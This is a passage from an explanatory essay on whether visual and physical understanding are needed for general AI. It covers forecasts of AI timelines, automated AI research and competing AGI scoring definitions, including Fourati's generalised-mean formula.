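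Erdil combines the two explanations. He expects AI to do well early on tasks that are new in evolutionary terms, or for which it can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. This fits more of the cases than either explanation alone, although two factors can easily account for almost any result afterwards. The difference matters for the fourth step of the argument. If the main problem is data, companies can reduce it by spending money on recordings and simulators, but if the brain has learning methods that nobody has discovered, the wait could be much longer.

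### AI-complete problems

Some researchers claimed that a machine could solve vision only by solving the rest of intelligence as well. They called such problems "AI-complete", a term Fanya Montalvo coined by analogy with the "NP-complete" problems of computer science. Anyone who found a fast method for one NP-complete problem could convert it into a fast method for thousands of others.

Vision seemed to belong in this category because understanding an image requires knowledge that the image leaves out. To explain why the photograph of Obama is funny, a program has to know about scales, mirrors, vanity and presidents. Other photographs require knowledge of other things, and there is no obvious limit to what a program would have to know to understand them all.

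Computer scientists have proved that NP-complete problems can be converted into one another, but nobody has a comparable proof that vision is AI-complete. Any question can trivially be converted into a vision problem by printing it on a sheet of paper, photographing it and asking for the answer. If answering counts as vision, then vision is certainly AI-complete, but only because the word now covers any question. Lists of AI-complete problems used to include narrower tasks such as object recognition and translation, and machines became good at both without general intelligence.

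If full scene understanding is AI-complete, it will arrive together with general AI, but that could be in two years or in fifty.

### Earlier forecasts

Forecasts about vision and general AI have gone wrong in both directions.

| Year | Forecast or verdict | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Herbert Simon: machines will do any work a man can do within 20 years | Wrong by at least 41 years |
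| 1966 | Papert: a large part of a visual system in one summer | Recognition took until the 2010s |
| 1988 | Moravec: a one-year-old's perception and mobility are "difficult or impossible" | Right for decades; much less so for perception since 2012 |
| 2012 | Karpathy: "very, very far" from understanding scenes as people do | Large gains on questions about images; robots still unreliable |
| 2024 | Erdil: AI will automate research before plumbing or surgery | On course, but not yet complete |

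Karpathy's post is the most instructive because he was right about so much of the problem. But he was sceptical that the answer was "lots more data from images, video, maybe text" and a clever learning algorithm, which is roughly how today's vision-language models came about. He thought machines might also need bodies, but they can answer most questions about photographs without them.

Karpathy gave no date, so nobody can score "very, very far" exactly. His post appeared on 22 October 2012, the same autumn that a deep network won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin. He couldn't see how anyone would begin, yet the methods that would take the field most of the way were already working on an easier task. Being unable to imagine a solution is therefore poor evidence that it is far away. The photograph is no longer a good test, because a model's training data could include his explanation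 of the joke.

In October 2025 Karpathy gave a more definite estimate, that general AI was about a decade away. He now thought the remaining problems were difficult but "tractable", according to the transcript in *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025). He described the estimate as an intuition from about 15 years of watching other people's predictions.

### The case that physical understanding is central

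LeCun and Li think that a machine without a good model of the physical world is missing something basic. Moravec's writing supports this view. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it works only because it rests on much older knowledge of the world. Narayanan similarly speculates that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for a machine to learn.

If they are right, AI that learns mostly from text will do well where the rules are explicit and make odd mistakes elsewhere. The Claude models that behaved worse with a simulated robot than in text are an example, because they failed to connect what they knew to what was in front of them. Much valuable work involves making that connection from things nobody has written down yet, as when a chemist notices that a solution has gone slightly cloudy or a builder notices that a wall is leaning. LeCun's estimate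 of how much a small child sees is meant to show that people get this knowledge largely through sight.

This position is hard to defend because AI has done so much without what its supporters consider necessary. They have to say which important abilities AI can't gain without it, and the list has been getting shorter.

### The case that the gap is closing

Others accept that physical understanding matters but expect machines to acquire it soon. The best scores on ERQA and BabyVision have each risen by more than 30 points, and the best general models have begun to outscore purpose-built robot models. Much of this progress came from models that were also improving at mathematics and programming. Such progress would be surprising if better machine vision required an idea that researchers don't yet have.

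Driverless cars are a less encouraging precedent than object recognition. Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, as Narayanan notes, and its cars still got into trouble at a freeway closure in November 2026. Rare situations may take a system much longer to handle than ordinary ones. Gains on one test can also fail to carry over to another, as when one model's BabyVision score jumped and its ERQA score hardly moved.

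### Mathematics before laundry

A third group thinks the question matters less than it seems, because AI can transform research and much of the economy without understanding physical environments such as kitchens.

In 2026, AI settled famous open problems in mathematics, while the best general model completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks on real robots. Advanced mathematics evidently doesn't require much skill at seeing or handling objects.

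These results also fit Narayanan's view that AI reasons best where it can get quick and accurate feedback. A computer can check each step of a formal proof, but no program can reliably check whether a legal argument is persuasive or a business plan is sound. Success in mathematics therefore doesn't guarantee success in work that is harder to check. But at least in mathematics, the results count against his January 2026 claim that superhuman reasoning is a myth.

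AI research is a more important test, because systems that automate it could speed up everything else. It is done mostly on computers, and programs can measure its results. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR thinks Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

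The forecasters extrapolated several trends, including how well AI chooses research directions and how many of Anthropic's research tasks it automates. Most of the simple methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and a more complex model gave February 2027. None of these forecasts treats vision or robotics as a separate obstacle.

The dates should be treated with caution. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November. Before that, the group had overestimated the pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had reached only about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, a figure later revised to about 75%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an earlier forecast, gives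 just under a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. That is double the estimate given shortly before, and the forecast describes such guesses as unstable.

Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Vision matters more to that forecast, because architects, radiologists and engineers spend much of their time interpreting images. An AI that misreads scans could still improve a training program, but it could not replace a radiologist. Factories and hospitals also need people or machines that can handle physical objects, so research could speed up greatly while much of the economy changed slowly.

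### How the definition changes the answer

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. Its test covers ten abilities, each worth 10 points. Vision is one of them, along with mathematics, reasoning, hearing and several kinds of memory. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57.

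GPT-5 got 4 of the 10 points for visual processing. It earned 2 of 4 for perception and 2 of 3 for generating images and video, but none of the remaining 3, which were for visual reasoning and scanning complicated images. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and later models would surely do better. Part of scene understanding is scored under other headings. Keeping track of a location, for instance, counts as working memory, where GPT-5 got 1 of the 4 points for visual tasks.

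The definition deliberately excludes motor skills and touch. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), it omits six of the 16 domains in one version of the underlying theory of human abilities, all of them physical or sensory. That theory may also undervalue everyday physical skills, because psychologists built it by analysing differences in people's test scores, which reveal little about a skill that nearly everyone has. If Erdil is right that evolution has made people similar in the skills that are hardest for machines to copy, a definition based on human intelligence tests will tend to leave those skills out.

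A future system that was perfect at nine of the abilities but had GPT-5's 40% for vision would score 9 × 10 + 4 = 94. A system with no vision at all could still score 90. Strictly, only 100 counts as AGI, but either total makes AGI look nearly achieved. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a sum can hide a weakness that holds the whole system back, and they recommend looking at all ten scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes a related objection to equal weights, which is that a system could collect 9 points for speed while being unable to retain anything it learns.

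Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way of averaging. If the n abilities have scores s₁ to sₙ, then:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p penalise uneven scores more heavily. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the nth root, and as p falls without limit the result approaches the lowest single score. Here is the imaginary system again, with a second version that scores only 10% for vision:

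| Method | Vision at 40% | Vision at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 94% | 91% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 91% | 79% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 87% | 53% |
| Lowest score | 40% | 10% |

Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which reduces GPT-5's score from 58% (a point above the published total) to 24%. Most of that drop comes from GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories, not from vision. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the 24% depends partly on the number he chose.

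Changing the weights can matter even more than changing the average. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives sensorimotor ability half the total and divides the other half equally among four mental abilities, one of them visual. Suppose the imaginary system scores 40% on vision, 100% on the other three mental abilities and 10% on sensorimotor tasks. Its mental average is 85%, so its total is 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 10% = 47.5%. The same system seemed 94% of the way to general AI before the weights changed.

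Which set of weights is better depends on what someone wants to know. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* mentions making a sandwich only in passing and treats original research and leading a company as especially important. Someone who wants help at home might reverse that order. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by giving other kinds of AI their own names. "Recursive AI" could do all AI research without people, and "Replacement AI" could do almost every job better and more cheaply, including physical ones. Weak scene understanding is strong evidence that Replacement AI has not arrived, but it doesn't help much in predicting how soon Recursive AI will.

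### What would change people's minds

The strongest evidence against LeCun and Li's position would be a company handing over its AI research to systems that still couldn't do household tasks such as loading a dishwasher. To look for evidence in their favour, researchers could train two models with the same design and the same amount of computation, one on text alone and the other on text, video and robot data, then test both on written problems that have nothing to do with physical objects. If the second model reasoned better, physical experience would be contributing to general intelligence. If it did better only on tasks involving scenes and robots, physical understanding would look more like a separate skill.

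The next year of robot results is important for people who expect the gap to close. Their case would be weaker if progress slowed from its fast pace since September 2026 to the earlier average. It would be weaker still if scores kept rising on published tests but not on newly written ones, or if robots kept failing in homes they had never seen.

The forecasts of automated research are the easiest to check because they have dates. If the leading companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2028, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, then Lifland and colleagues overestimated the speed of progress. Weak vision would explain the delay only if the companies still needed those researchers to interpret images or run physical experiments, rather than to choose research questions and catch mistakes in reasoning.
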